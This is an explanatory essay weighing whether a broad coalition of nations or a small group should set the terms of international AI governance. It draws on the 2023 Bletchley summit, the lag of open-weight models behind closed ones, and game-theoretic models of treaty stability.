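# Should a broad coalition of nations or a small group of countries set the terms of international AI governance?

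## What setting the terms of AI governance means, and who could do it

International AI governance is the rules, agreements and institutions through which states try to shape how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence across borders. It has no central authority. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) repeats a United Nations advisory body's finding that governments, companies and international organisations have adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, but no comprehensive framework coordinates them. Only a few states take part continuously in the most significant of these efforts.

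The dispute over who should write the rules for AI is separate from the dispute over what they should contain. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, an Indian minister argued that a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, should shape the rules for technology. This claim is hard to evaluate without knowing what rules there are to write.

### What the terms consist of

The terms of governance are the thresholds, tests, reporting duties, conditions of access and penalties that apply to AI across borders. All five already exist somewhere, at least in draft.

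A threshold is a line beyond which stricter duties begin. The European Union's AI Act sets one by sorting uses of AI by risk (Klein and Patrick, 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*). High-risk systems face tougher rules on data quality, cybersecurity and safety testing, and a few uses, such as social scoring, are illegal.

AI models are usually tested before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models from American developers for safety problems, and events in 2026 showed how much that work depends on the US government. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, but had reversed the request by October.

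A reporting duty obliges a developer or a government to tell others when something goes wrong. One exists in draft in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), whose signatories ask governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.)

Conditions of access determine who may have the technology. The main example is export controls, which legally allow a government to forbid the supply of a technology to foreigners or require a license for it. The United States applies them to advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new US restrictions on AI chips among the strains on relations with China in November.

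As for penalties, companies that break the EU's AI Act face fines.

The Act is binding law because a regulator can enforce it with fines, whether or not a company agrees to it. China's Generative AI Measures, in force since August 2023, are also binding and restrict what chatbots may produce, including content about the "subversion of state power". By contrast, in July 2023 the Biden administration agreed on "voluntary safeguards", including security testing, with seven leading AI companies. A company that broke these commitments risked little beyond its reputation.

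States dealing with one another face the same choice between treaties, which bind those that ratify them, and non-binding declarations. Klein and Patrick expect declarations to come first in AI, because negotiating and ratifying a convention is slow and, for many AI issues, impossible in the short and medium term. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* notes that voluntary commitments lack enforcement mechanisms and that a change of leadership can derail them. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, are a little more hopeful about soft law, meaning informal standards of behaviour. They argue that these standards are vaguer and harder to enforce than hard law, but that states and companies sometimes adopt them.

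### Three questions that people run together

"Who sets the terms?" can mean at least three things: how many states write the rules, how many have to follow them, and whether the writers include the leading countries, the United States and China, where developers build the strongest models. The answers can vary independently, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the others.

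In 2021, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, produced a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. All 193 of its member states at the time adopted it, so the group setting the terms was about as broad as it could be. But the recommendation is not binding, and the United States, which was outside UNESCO in 2021 and rejoined in July 2023, had still not adopted it when Klein and Patrick wrote in March 2024. Chip export controls are close to the reverse, since one government writes them and they affect buyers all over the world. Maas and Villalobos class such controls as unilateral regulation with effects outside the country that makes it, and treat this as a rival strategy to building international institutions.

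The EU's AI Act fits neither pattern. A bloc of states wrote it, it binds, and neither leading country had a vote.

The Indian minister's claim at Bletchley was, on its face, about how many countries write the rules, but much of its force comes from how many must follow them. A state that must follow rules it had no part in writing is a rule-taker, and it can object to that position even if it accepts the content of the rules. Whether the leading countries take part also affects whether the rules reach the companies that build frontier models. If fifty governments agreed on a testing standard without the United States and China, they would have legal power over a laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing only through what it sells in their markets.

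### Four arrangements

Four kinds of arrangement could produce the terms.

The narrowest arrangement is a deal between the two leading powers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

A small group is a few states that write rules among themselves, such as the G7 (seven large, rich democracies) or the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Scholars call this minilateralism. The World Economic Forum describes its members as joined by shared interests more than shared values, and says its main attraction is speed. The I2U2 partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, for example, held a leaders' summit less than a year after it formed. In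 AI, Britain and Canada renewed a security partnership in October 2026. They will share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). iTnews reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* that the G7 has worked on a "trusted partners" scheme. A small group may or may not include a leading country. The United States, for example, belongs to the G7 but has no part in the British-Canadian partnership.

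A broad coalition brings together dozens of states from several regions without claiming to include everyone. The closest current example is the September call published by Finland's president, though it is small. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries had signed it at publication, along with the president of the European Commission. They came from Europe, Africa, the Gulf, Central and Southeast Asia, Australia and Canada. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards, and a possible new international institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Neither leading country signed. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria had not signed at that point either, and a coalition without those four is missing a large part of the world's internet users.

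A universal body is an institution open to every state, such as the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's 2024 Global Digital Compact, annexed to a resolution called the Pact for the Future, covers AI and other digital technologies.

| Arrangement | Example | Who wrote it | Whom it binds or addresses | United States and China among the writers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers | Incident channel, September 2026 | Two states | The same two | Both |
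| Small group | British-Canadian partnership, October 2026 | Two states | The same two | Neither |
| Broad coalition | Finnish president's text, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Binds nobody; addresses companies, governments and UN members | Neither |
| Universal body | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | The UN's member states | All members, as soft law | Both |

The word "multilateral" does little to distinguish these, because it can apply to three allies as well as to the UN General Assembly. The classic definition, which Natorski takes from the political scientist John Ruggie, is coordination among three or more states according to general principles of conduct.

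Several of these arrangements could also exist at once. Klein and Patrick expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge and with membership that varies by task. Spreading the benefits of AI or building scientific understanding might suit a wide membership, while some other work may be feasible only among a few countries with the relevant capabilities. Klein and Patrick acknowledge that institutions can duplicate each other or leave gaps, and that a government that dislikes a decision in one forum can seek a better one elsewhere. If they are right, the choice between a broad coalition and a small group should be made separately for each term, since the countries best placed to write an incident-reporting format may be the wrong ones to set rules for chip licences.

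### Where the models and the chips are

Under any of these designs, bargaining starts from a very uneven distribution of capability. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compared its score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with those of its closest rivals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi scored 55, and another Anthropic model, one from OpenAI and one from Google each scored 53. These five models came from four companies, three American and one Chinese.

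Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, is a second source of power. A company can have a leading model without having enough compute. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that in July Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Klein and Patrick observed in 2024 that only a handful of countries develop advanced chips.

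Other countries have different bargaining assets. A middle power, such as Britain, Canada or Germany, has significant economic or diplomatic influence but does not lead in frontier AI. A large digital market, such as India, Indonesia, Brazil or Nigeria, has hundreds of millions, or many tens of millions, of people online. These countries have customers that AI companies want, but they depend heavily on foreign models and chips.

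### The three-month lag

Open-weight models complicate the idea that whoever governs a few companies governs AI. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which are most of what one needs to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that anyone can then download such a model, run it and build on it. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it only through the developer's service or an approved partner's.

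In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

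The lag varies. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until a better open model appears. The lags of earlier flagship releases ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, using its own index of capability, finds an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to a test they have seen, so the private figure may be a better measure of general ability, although it predates the Kimi K3 models. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with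 models they did not release. The three-month figure is therefore best read as the gap between the best model on sale and the best one available to download. The gap between the best model in existence and the best downloadable one is probably wider.

The lag limits how long a group could control access. The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and shut off the service, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so. But nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copies.

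Raschka's and Willison's dates allow a rough worked example. Claude Fable 5.1 set the relevant score on 1 September 2026. Suppose the United States and its allies had agreed that day to sell models of that standard only to approved buyers. A buyer they rejected could have used Moonshot's paid service 52 days later, and 12 days after that could have downloaded the weights without needing anyone's permission. The restriction would have lasted longer for some abilities, because models with equal scores on an index are not equally skilled at everything. But the allies would have had no say over when it ended, because that was Moonshot's decision and only China's government had direct authority over the company.

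The lag therefore affects which countries need to help write the terms. Without Chinese open-weight models, it would grow, on Raschka's figures, to as much as about six months, which is how far Ergo is behind the frontier. The US government has authority over Amazon, but a small group that excludes China cannot get that extra time by itself.

Freely downloadable models also limit what a club can offer. A club is a group that gives its members a benefit it can withhold from outsiders, such as early access to frontier models. If a close substitute is free to download after three months, membership gives roughly three months' advantage. That may still matter a lot in computer security. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the model GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Even a few weeks' head start on a capability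 like that gives defenders time to patch.

For the same reason, the members of a group could lose their whole public lead if they held back each new model for three months of testing while developers elsewhere did not. The outsiders would be free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without holding back themselves.

A government or company that downloads the open weights of a very large model still needs data centres full of advanced chips to serve it to millions of people. Moonshot itself ran short of capacity in July. A country that controls the supply of chips therefore keeps some influence over how widely others can use a model, even after its weights are public.

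## How the question was argued at Bletchley Park in 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, north of London. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's Minister of State for Electronics and IT, spoke in the opening plenary. No official transcript or recording of his speech appears to be public, and press reports disagree about its wording.

In *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), an ANI news agency report carried by ThePrint, Chandrasekhar said that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had argued for years that a coalition of nations should drive the future of technology "rather than one country or two countries". This covered innovation, partnerships and the institutions that regulate technology. His one reason was that such a framework is "a lot more sustainable". EPR Magazine's *India prioritises AI safety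 in global collaboration at Bletchley Park* (2023) instead says that the coalition should steer technology "rather than a handful", and presents sustainability as a quality the framework should have rather than a reason to prefer a coalition.

These are different claims. In a speech about AI, "one country or two countries" almost certainly means the United States and China, and someone who objects to those two deciding everything might accept rules from the G7. Objecting to "a handful" would rule out the G7 as well. ANI's version is probably closer to what he said, because its grammar breaks down the way speech does, while EPR's reads like an edited press release. That guess favours the narrower claim, which objects only to one or two countries deciding.

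Under either wording, Chandrasekhar did not say how many countries he had in mind, whether they should include the United States and China, how members would settle disagreements or whether their rules would bind anyone. Twenty countries from four continents would fit his description, and so would a large group of democracies that excluded China. He seems to have been comfortable with the second kind of coalition. ANI reported that on the following day he would discuss a framework for AI "among like-minded nations", and IndiaAI (2023), an Indian government site, quoted him that day on a growing consensus among "all like-minded countries".

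He also did not explain why a coalition's rules would last longer. One possible reason is that a framework that depends on one government can end when that government changes its mind. The Trump administration's short-lived request in 2026 to keep new models from Britain's testing institute is an example. States may also comply more willingly with rules they helped to write. But a coalition has more members who can leave, and it needs more governments' consent to update a rule, which is a handicap when the technology changes within months.

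### What the social media argument supports

Chandrasekhar supported his argument with the example of social media. He said governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation over the past 10 to 15 years, which led to the toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation" of today's internet, and he did not want the same to happen with AI.

Taken by itself, this argument is about timing. One government, or two acting together, would have avoided the mistake he described by legislating early. If anything, the argument favours a small group, because a few states can usually agree faster than dozens.

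It supports a coalition only if the countries suffering the harm had too little power over the companies causing it, a premise he did not state in either report. The largest social media companies outside China were American, and the US government could decide how strictly to regulate them without suffering the harm done in India or Nigeria. If that was the problem, earlier regulation by Washington alone might have protected only Americans. But even with this premise, the argument supports giving affected countries a say more than it supports any particular number of countries. A state with a big enough market can also set conditions for a foreign company's local service without joining a coalition.

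Two days later he also qualified his point about timing. He told reporters in New Delhi again that innovation must not get ahead of regulation, according to The Morung Express's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework* (2023), but added that India had warned the summit against demonising technology to the point of regulating it "out of existence". So he wanted early but light rules, and he did not say who would decide when those two aims conflicted.

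### Whom Britain invited

Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, wrote in October that about 100 people would attend because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). About 150 eventually came.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the political case for the invitation list a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He was inviting civil society, the companies pioneering AI and "the countries most advanced in using it". He included China, arguing that no serious strategy was possible without at least trying to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers".

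On this principle, a country earned its seat by capability. Chandrasekhar's principle seems to have given weight to the number of countries at the table, whatever they could build. The actual list was a compromise, since it included Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines, which were not considered leading AI powers. The government later defended the result on grounds of representation as well, stating in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the countries behind the summit's declaration accounted for most of the world's population and economy. That is right, though China and India make up much of the population, and 28 countries are only about a seventh of the UN's membership.

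Inviting China was contentious in Britain. Some lawmakers asked whether a technological rival and military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Sunak (2023) answered them at the close of the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, saying that some had told him not to invite China, others had told him he could never get an agreement with it, and "both were wrong". The case for engaging China has grown stronger since then because the best open-weight model is now Chinese.

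*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, expressed doubt that Britain, the summit's host, could diverge enough from the United States to be an independent arbiter, given the two countries' shared security policy, research ties and commercial interest in AI.

### Washington, Beijing and Seoul

On 1 November, while ministers met at Bletchley, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US Embassy in London announcing a US AI Safety Institute to set standards for testing models. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier. Harris also presented new requirements for the government's own use of AI and said these domestic policies were intended to "serve as a model for global policy" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She said new international rules would come from work with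 "allies and partners", though she also promised to work with the G7, the UN and governments of the Global South.

This is close to what Chandrasekhar objected to, one country writing rules and others adopting them, although Harris was proposing to lead by example. The United States had already used this method for a declaration on military AI, which it issued in February and 30 other countries had endorsed by November. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists Liberia, Malawi and Singapore among them. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria had not endorsed it.

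The G7 was following a similar sequence. On 30 October it had published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A policymaker familiar with the talks told CSIS that the code was meant to establish common language for more ambitious proposals later, beginning with like-minded allies and working outward. On this view, a small group could grow into a broad coalition. The weakness, from India's side, is that countries joining later would have had no part in writing the text.

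Raimondo (2023), the US commerce secretary, recalled a different precedent in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*. In the nuclear age, she said, superpowers had come together to create "global mechanisms of assurance". But she called AI a more complex problem, one that involves all nations and the private sector.

China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, asked for more "representation and voice" for developing countries. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quoted his call for an international mechanism with "broad participation", which is roughly Chandrasekhar's position. The state-run Global Times, in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), described the same mechanism as having "universal participation", which points towards a body open to every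 state, such as the UN, rather than a coalition. The difference in wording may be only a matter of translation.

Wu also wanted AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms, which would have given developing countries something more tangible than a vote. Another Chinese participant, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was more worried about open release. Yi chaired a discussion of unpredictable advances, and the summary published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes the warning that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities after its release. Yi also argued that national safety institutes were not enough and that countries needed a network of them.

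South Korea made the most definite proposal for a new institution. Its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, The Korea Times reported in *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). President Yoon Suk Yeol, joining by video, offered "active support" for it, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). The motives were partly national. Lee (2023) wrote in a newspaper article that South Korea aimed to position itself as "a global rules-setter". Support for the idea has since weakened in Seoul, where a later president, Lee Jae Myung, has described agreed norms as more urgent than a new institution, MLex reported.

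### What 28 countries agreed to

These speeches could not affect the summit's main text. Delegations had settled it before they travelled, as Donelan told the opening session in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, and Britain published it that morning. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it, including the two leading countries and four large digital markets (India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria).

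*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Its signatories set out to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. Each country would also build its own risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law.

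The Declaration sets few terms of governance. It has no capability threshold or penalties, and it does not restrict who may have the technology. The signatories affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through evaluations, and encouraged developers to be transparent about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. They also welcomed policies that help developing countries build capacity. The text commits no money to this, although Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others separately announced £80 million for work with innovators in Africa.

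Under the Declaration, each country writes its own rules. The signatories planned to cooperate through "existing international fora" and further summits, which left no place for Lee's new UN organisation. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the Declaration would have no real impact on regulation and that the EU's draft AI Act, the American executive order and the G7 texts all had more substance. Her criticism is fair on regulation, but it overlooks the diplomatic result that the United States and China had signed the same description of the danger.

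The wide group did produce one practical result, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. All the countries present backed it, and each agreed to nominate experts. Sunak compared it to the UN's climate science panel. An interim version was ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Governments can agree on what is known more easily than on what to do, and doing so commits them to very little.

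### The narrower circle on the second day

According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023), Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" on 2 November. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN among those due to attend in person, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore due to join by video. The companies joined for a second session. Chandrasekhar spent the day in two separate ministerial round tables.

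Reports conflicted over whether China took part on the second day. eNCA, a South African broadcaster, reported that Britain had not invited China to that day's more sensitive discussions. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join sessions where like-minded countries were working together. The day after the summit, however, China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, although Britain had not listed him and he did not appear in the group photograph. Wu most likely attended the ministerial sessions but not the leaders' ones. This is consistent with CSIS's account of Seoul, which describes the same invitation list as at Bletchley, with China invited only at ministerial level.

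The leaders' meeting produced the agreement on testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) and the EU took part. The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments accepted a role in seeing that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models, before and after release, for risks to national security, public safety and society. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity and work towards shared standards.

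Accounts differ on which countries signed the commitment on testing before release. Cuéllar took part in the closed leaders' session as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had also signed, but the official list contradicts him. Reuters reported that China did not back the testing text and that the Chinese ministry declined to explain why.

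India was therefore among the countries that described the risks, but not among those that planned the tests. Under the agreement, the government of the country where a developer builds a model oversees its external testing, working with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Other countries where the model goes on sale may receive the results, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". The participants also said they would look to support testing capacity in developing countries. India could thus expect some information and help, but no part in choosing the tests. It kept its power over its own market, because the text leaves governments responsible for protecting their citizens where a model is in use.

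The agreement was still voluntary. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists stronger ideas that participants put off to later summits. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. One suggested treating a model above a certain capability as dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise, and another wanted governments to test models early in training. The smaller group, which included the companies, was no more ready to adopt these ideas than the larger group had been.

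The two days are only weak evidence that small groups are better than broad ones at moving from statements to action. The ten countries differed from the other 18 in more than number. They were mostly close American allies, and with the EU they had authority over nearly every company that would have to submit models for testing. It is also unclear whether Britain offered the text to India or Brazil. Singapore's presence suggests that a country with technical skills could join without being large or in the G7. Singapore had agreed to work directly with Britain's new safety institute on tools for evaluating models, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

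### Who was missing

Much of the criticism was about people and organisations rather than states. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) criticised an opaque selection process in which participants from outside government learned they had a place a month or less beforehand. A British visa took three weeks on average, and many from poorer countries would also have had to find money for the journey. The article suggested a larger event modelled on the UN climate conferences, with open dialogue alongside closed negotiations between governments.

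The official guest list, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), supports this. *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), by UKTN, reports that half of the 40 companies and industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. The list also includes 46 universities, institutes and civil society groups. None of these 86 organisations is Indian, Brazilian or Indonesian, and only one, the company Rise Networks, is Nigerian, although the governments of these large digital markets attended.

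Others objected to the agenda. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity", in part because it prioritised speculative future risks over harms already happening. A member of a Chilean research group wrote on an LSE blog that nobody in the group studied "rogue robots" and almost half were working on environmental questions such as data centres and extracting raw materials. A summit on frontier safety would leave out their work whoever was invited. This is a deeper problem for anyone who wants a broad coalition, because a government that accepts an invitation also accepts, more or less, the host's definition of the subject.

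The organisers replied that the summit was only part of a longer process. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), formal engagement with other countries and leading AI companies had begun in early September. Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, had held a round table with civil society groups, and the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK had hosted further discussions. The government told Parliament that this was an "inclusive public dialogue". That answer has some force against domestic critics but much less against critics abroad, since all four hosts were British and the feedback described to Parliament came from "hundreds of UK stakeholders". The Chair's Summary records that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and that many wanted governments to tackle present harms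 at the same time.

### India's next step

At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar invited every nation to two meetings in India in December 2023. One was an Indian AI summit, and the other was the annual summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), to be held in New Delhi from 12 to 14 December. GPAI was a forum for joint projects on AI policy with 28 member countries and the EU, and India chaired its council. Chandrasekhar told reporters on 3 November that the New Delhi gathering would take the discussion of risks further, and that by the time of the South Korean summit in 2024 "we will have the global framework in place".

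GPAI shows what sort of coalition India could call on. It began as a G7 initiative, but its members also included Australia, India and Mexico. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the New Delhi research institute MP-IDSA, points out that it left out China. GPAI met Chandrasekhar's test, since no single country or pair of countries ran it, but it could not have produced rules that applied to Chinese developers.

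The timetable was unrealistic. When leaders met for the Seoul summit in May 2024, there was no global framework to adopt. The same ten countries and the EU issued the follow-up to the testing agreement, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), again without India.

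## How the number of countries affects bargaining and compliance

Chandrasekhar's timetable may have failed because too many governments would have had to agree to a global framework. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about how many countries can cooperate. They see two problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Governments have to reach an agreement, and then stop countries from staying outside it while others bear the burden.

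### The case for a small group

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups are worse at providing collective goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Each member bears the full cost of its own contribution but gets only a small part of the benefit.

*A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (Falkner, 2015) explains why small groups should also bargain better. Their negotiators have fewer national circumstances to accommodate and fewer side deals to strike, and they have less reason to posture behind closed doors. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade pact, started with 23 countries and completed five rounds of tariff cuts in its first twenty years.

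The political scientist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím later popularised it. In his 2009 Foreign Policy essay *Minilateralism*, Naím proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. He called this the "magic number" and put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 percent of emissions. For nuclear proliferation it was 21. Naím expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic. He answered that any country could join later if it accepted the founders' rules, but countries that did so would still be following rules set by others.

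It is also hard to say how many countries a small group needs. Falkner found proposals for climate groups of two to twenty members, because their designers disagreed about which countries were relevant. The same problem arises with AI. Only two countries would qualify if membership depended on building frontier models, but India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria would all belong if it depended on having the people who will use them.

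Negotiating in a smaller group also does not change what countries want. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, after two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty, a few leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on a short political text. Falkner thinks they succeeded because they avoided the hardest issue, how to divide the cost of cutting emissions. The early GATT members had an easier task because each stood to gain from the trade the agreement opened up.

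### Counting the pairs

If every party has to settle its differences with every other, a negotiation among *n* parties involves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is one pair for two states, 378 for the 28 countries at Bletchley, and 18,528 for the 193 members of the UN. Going from 28 countries to 193 multiplies the membership by about seven and the number of pairs by 49.

These figures overstate the difficulty, because states often negotiate in blocs. Suppose the UN's members formed ten blocs of 19 or 20 countries. There would be 45 pairs of blocs and 1,767 pairs of countries within the same bloc. The total of 1,812 is about a tenth of the number without blocs. A host who drafts a text and collects comments needs even fewer conversations, 27 for a meeting of 28 countries. Kahler's *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992) draws on studies of such blocs, including the Cairns Group of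 farm exporters, which bargained together in the trade talks that began in 1986.

The number of pairs also doesn't reflect how hard it is for each pair to agree. The United States and China may need longer to agree than most of the other 377 pairs at Bletchley combined.

Blocs do not remove vetoes, however. In *Minilateralism*, a brief for India's Observer Research Foundation, Tirkey (2021) cites the economist Richard Baldwin, who attributed the stalled talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to an "impossible trinity": WTO rules apply to every member, need every member's consent and are enforceable through binding rulings. The Bletchley Declaration avoided this problem because it was not binding.

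### The case for many

Small groups favour countries that are already powerful. Kahler writes that after 1945 the United States opposed bilateral and discriminatory deals, partly because it believed they gave strong states more leverage over weak ones. Tirkey describes numbers as developing countries' greatest bargaining power, and notes that rich countries complain of a "tyranny of the majority". Fifty governments that refuse to sign separately can offer Washington more than the market and cooperation of a single country, provided that none of them makes its own deal.

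Tirkey's example of the Quad, a partnership of the United States, India, Japan and Australia, also supports Chandrasekhar's claim that a coalition would be "more sustainable". The first version of the Quad collapsed after Japan's prime minister resigned in 2007 and Australia elected a new prime minister, which shows that a small group can fail when two governments change. Tirkey still does not think India should avoid small groups, since they give it a part in decisions that it lacks in the UN Security Council.

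Broad participation may make states more willing to accept the rules. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that states with no part in drafting Council of Europe conventions have sometimes refused to ratify them and pressed for a UN process instead. But states do not always act on the texts they agree to. Fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice. The much smaller Global Partnership on AI had also made little progress towards meaningful rules, so size alone cannot explain the lack of progress.

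### A treaty among ten countries

There is no world government to make countries sign a treaty or keep to it. A lasting treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett built the standard theory of such treaties, and he formally proved Olson's conjecture about small groups in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). The example below uses a common version of the model in which countries choose how much to contribute. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) includes a closely related model as an exercise.

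Ten identical countries each choose an amount of effort, *q*, such as spending to reduce a shared danger. Each country receives a benefit equal to the total effort of all ten and bears a cost of *q*²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs it more than the one before.

A country outside the treaty considers only its own benefit. When its effort is *q*, one more unit adds 1 to its payoff and subtracts about *q*, so it stops at *q* = 1. If all ten countries do this, total effort is 10 and each country's payoff is 10 − ½ = 9.5.

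Now suppose *k* countries sign a treaty and choose the effort that is best for them jointly. A unit of effort by one member is worth 1 to each of the *k* members, so each chooses *q* = *k*. The members together contribute *k*² and the outsiders 10 − *k*. A member's net benefit is *k*²/2 + 10 − *k*. An outsider's is *k*² + 10 − *k* − ½, which is higher because the outsider gets the same benefit with much less effort.

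A member considering leaving a group of *k* countries knows that the others would reduce their effort from *k* to *k* − 1, so it compares its payoff as a member with the payoff it would get outside a group of *k* − 1.

| Members | Payoff for staying | Payoff for leaving | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
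| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

The largest stable group has three countries, assuming that a country stays if it would earn the same by leaving. A group of four is unstable because any member can earn 15.5 by leaving instead of 14 by staying. If all ten countries joined, each would earn 50, more than five times what it earns without a treaty, but any one of them could then earn 81.5 by leaving.

The gain from leaving is (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2. This doesn't depend on the number of countries in the world, so the limit would still be three with 193 countries.

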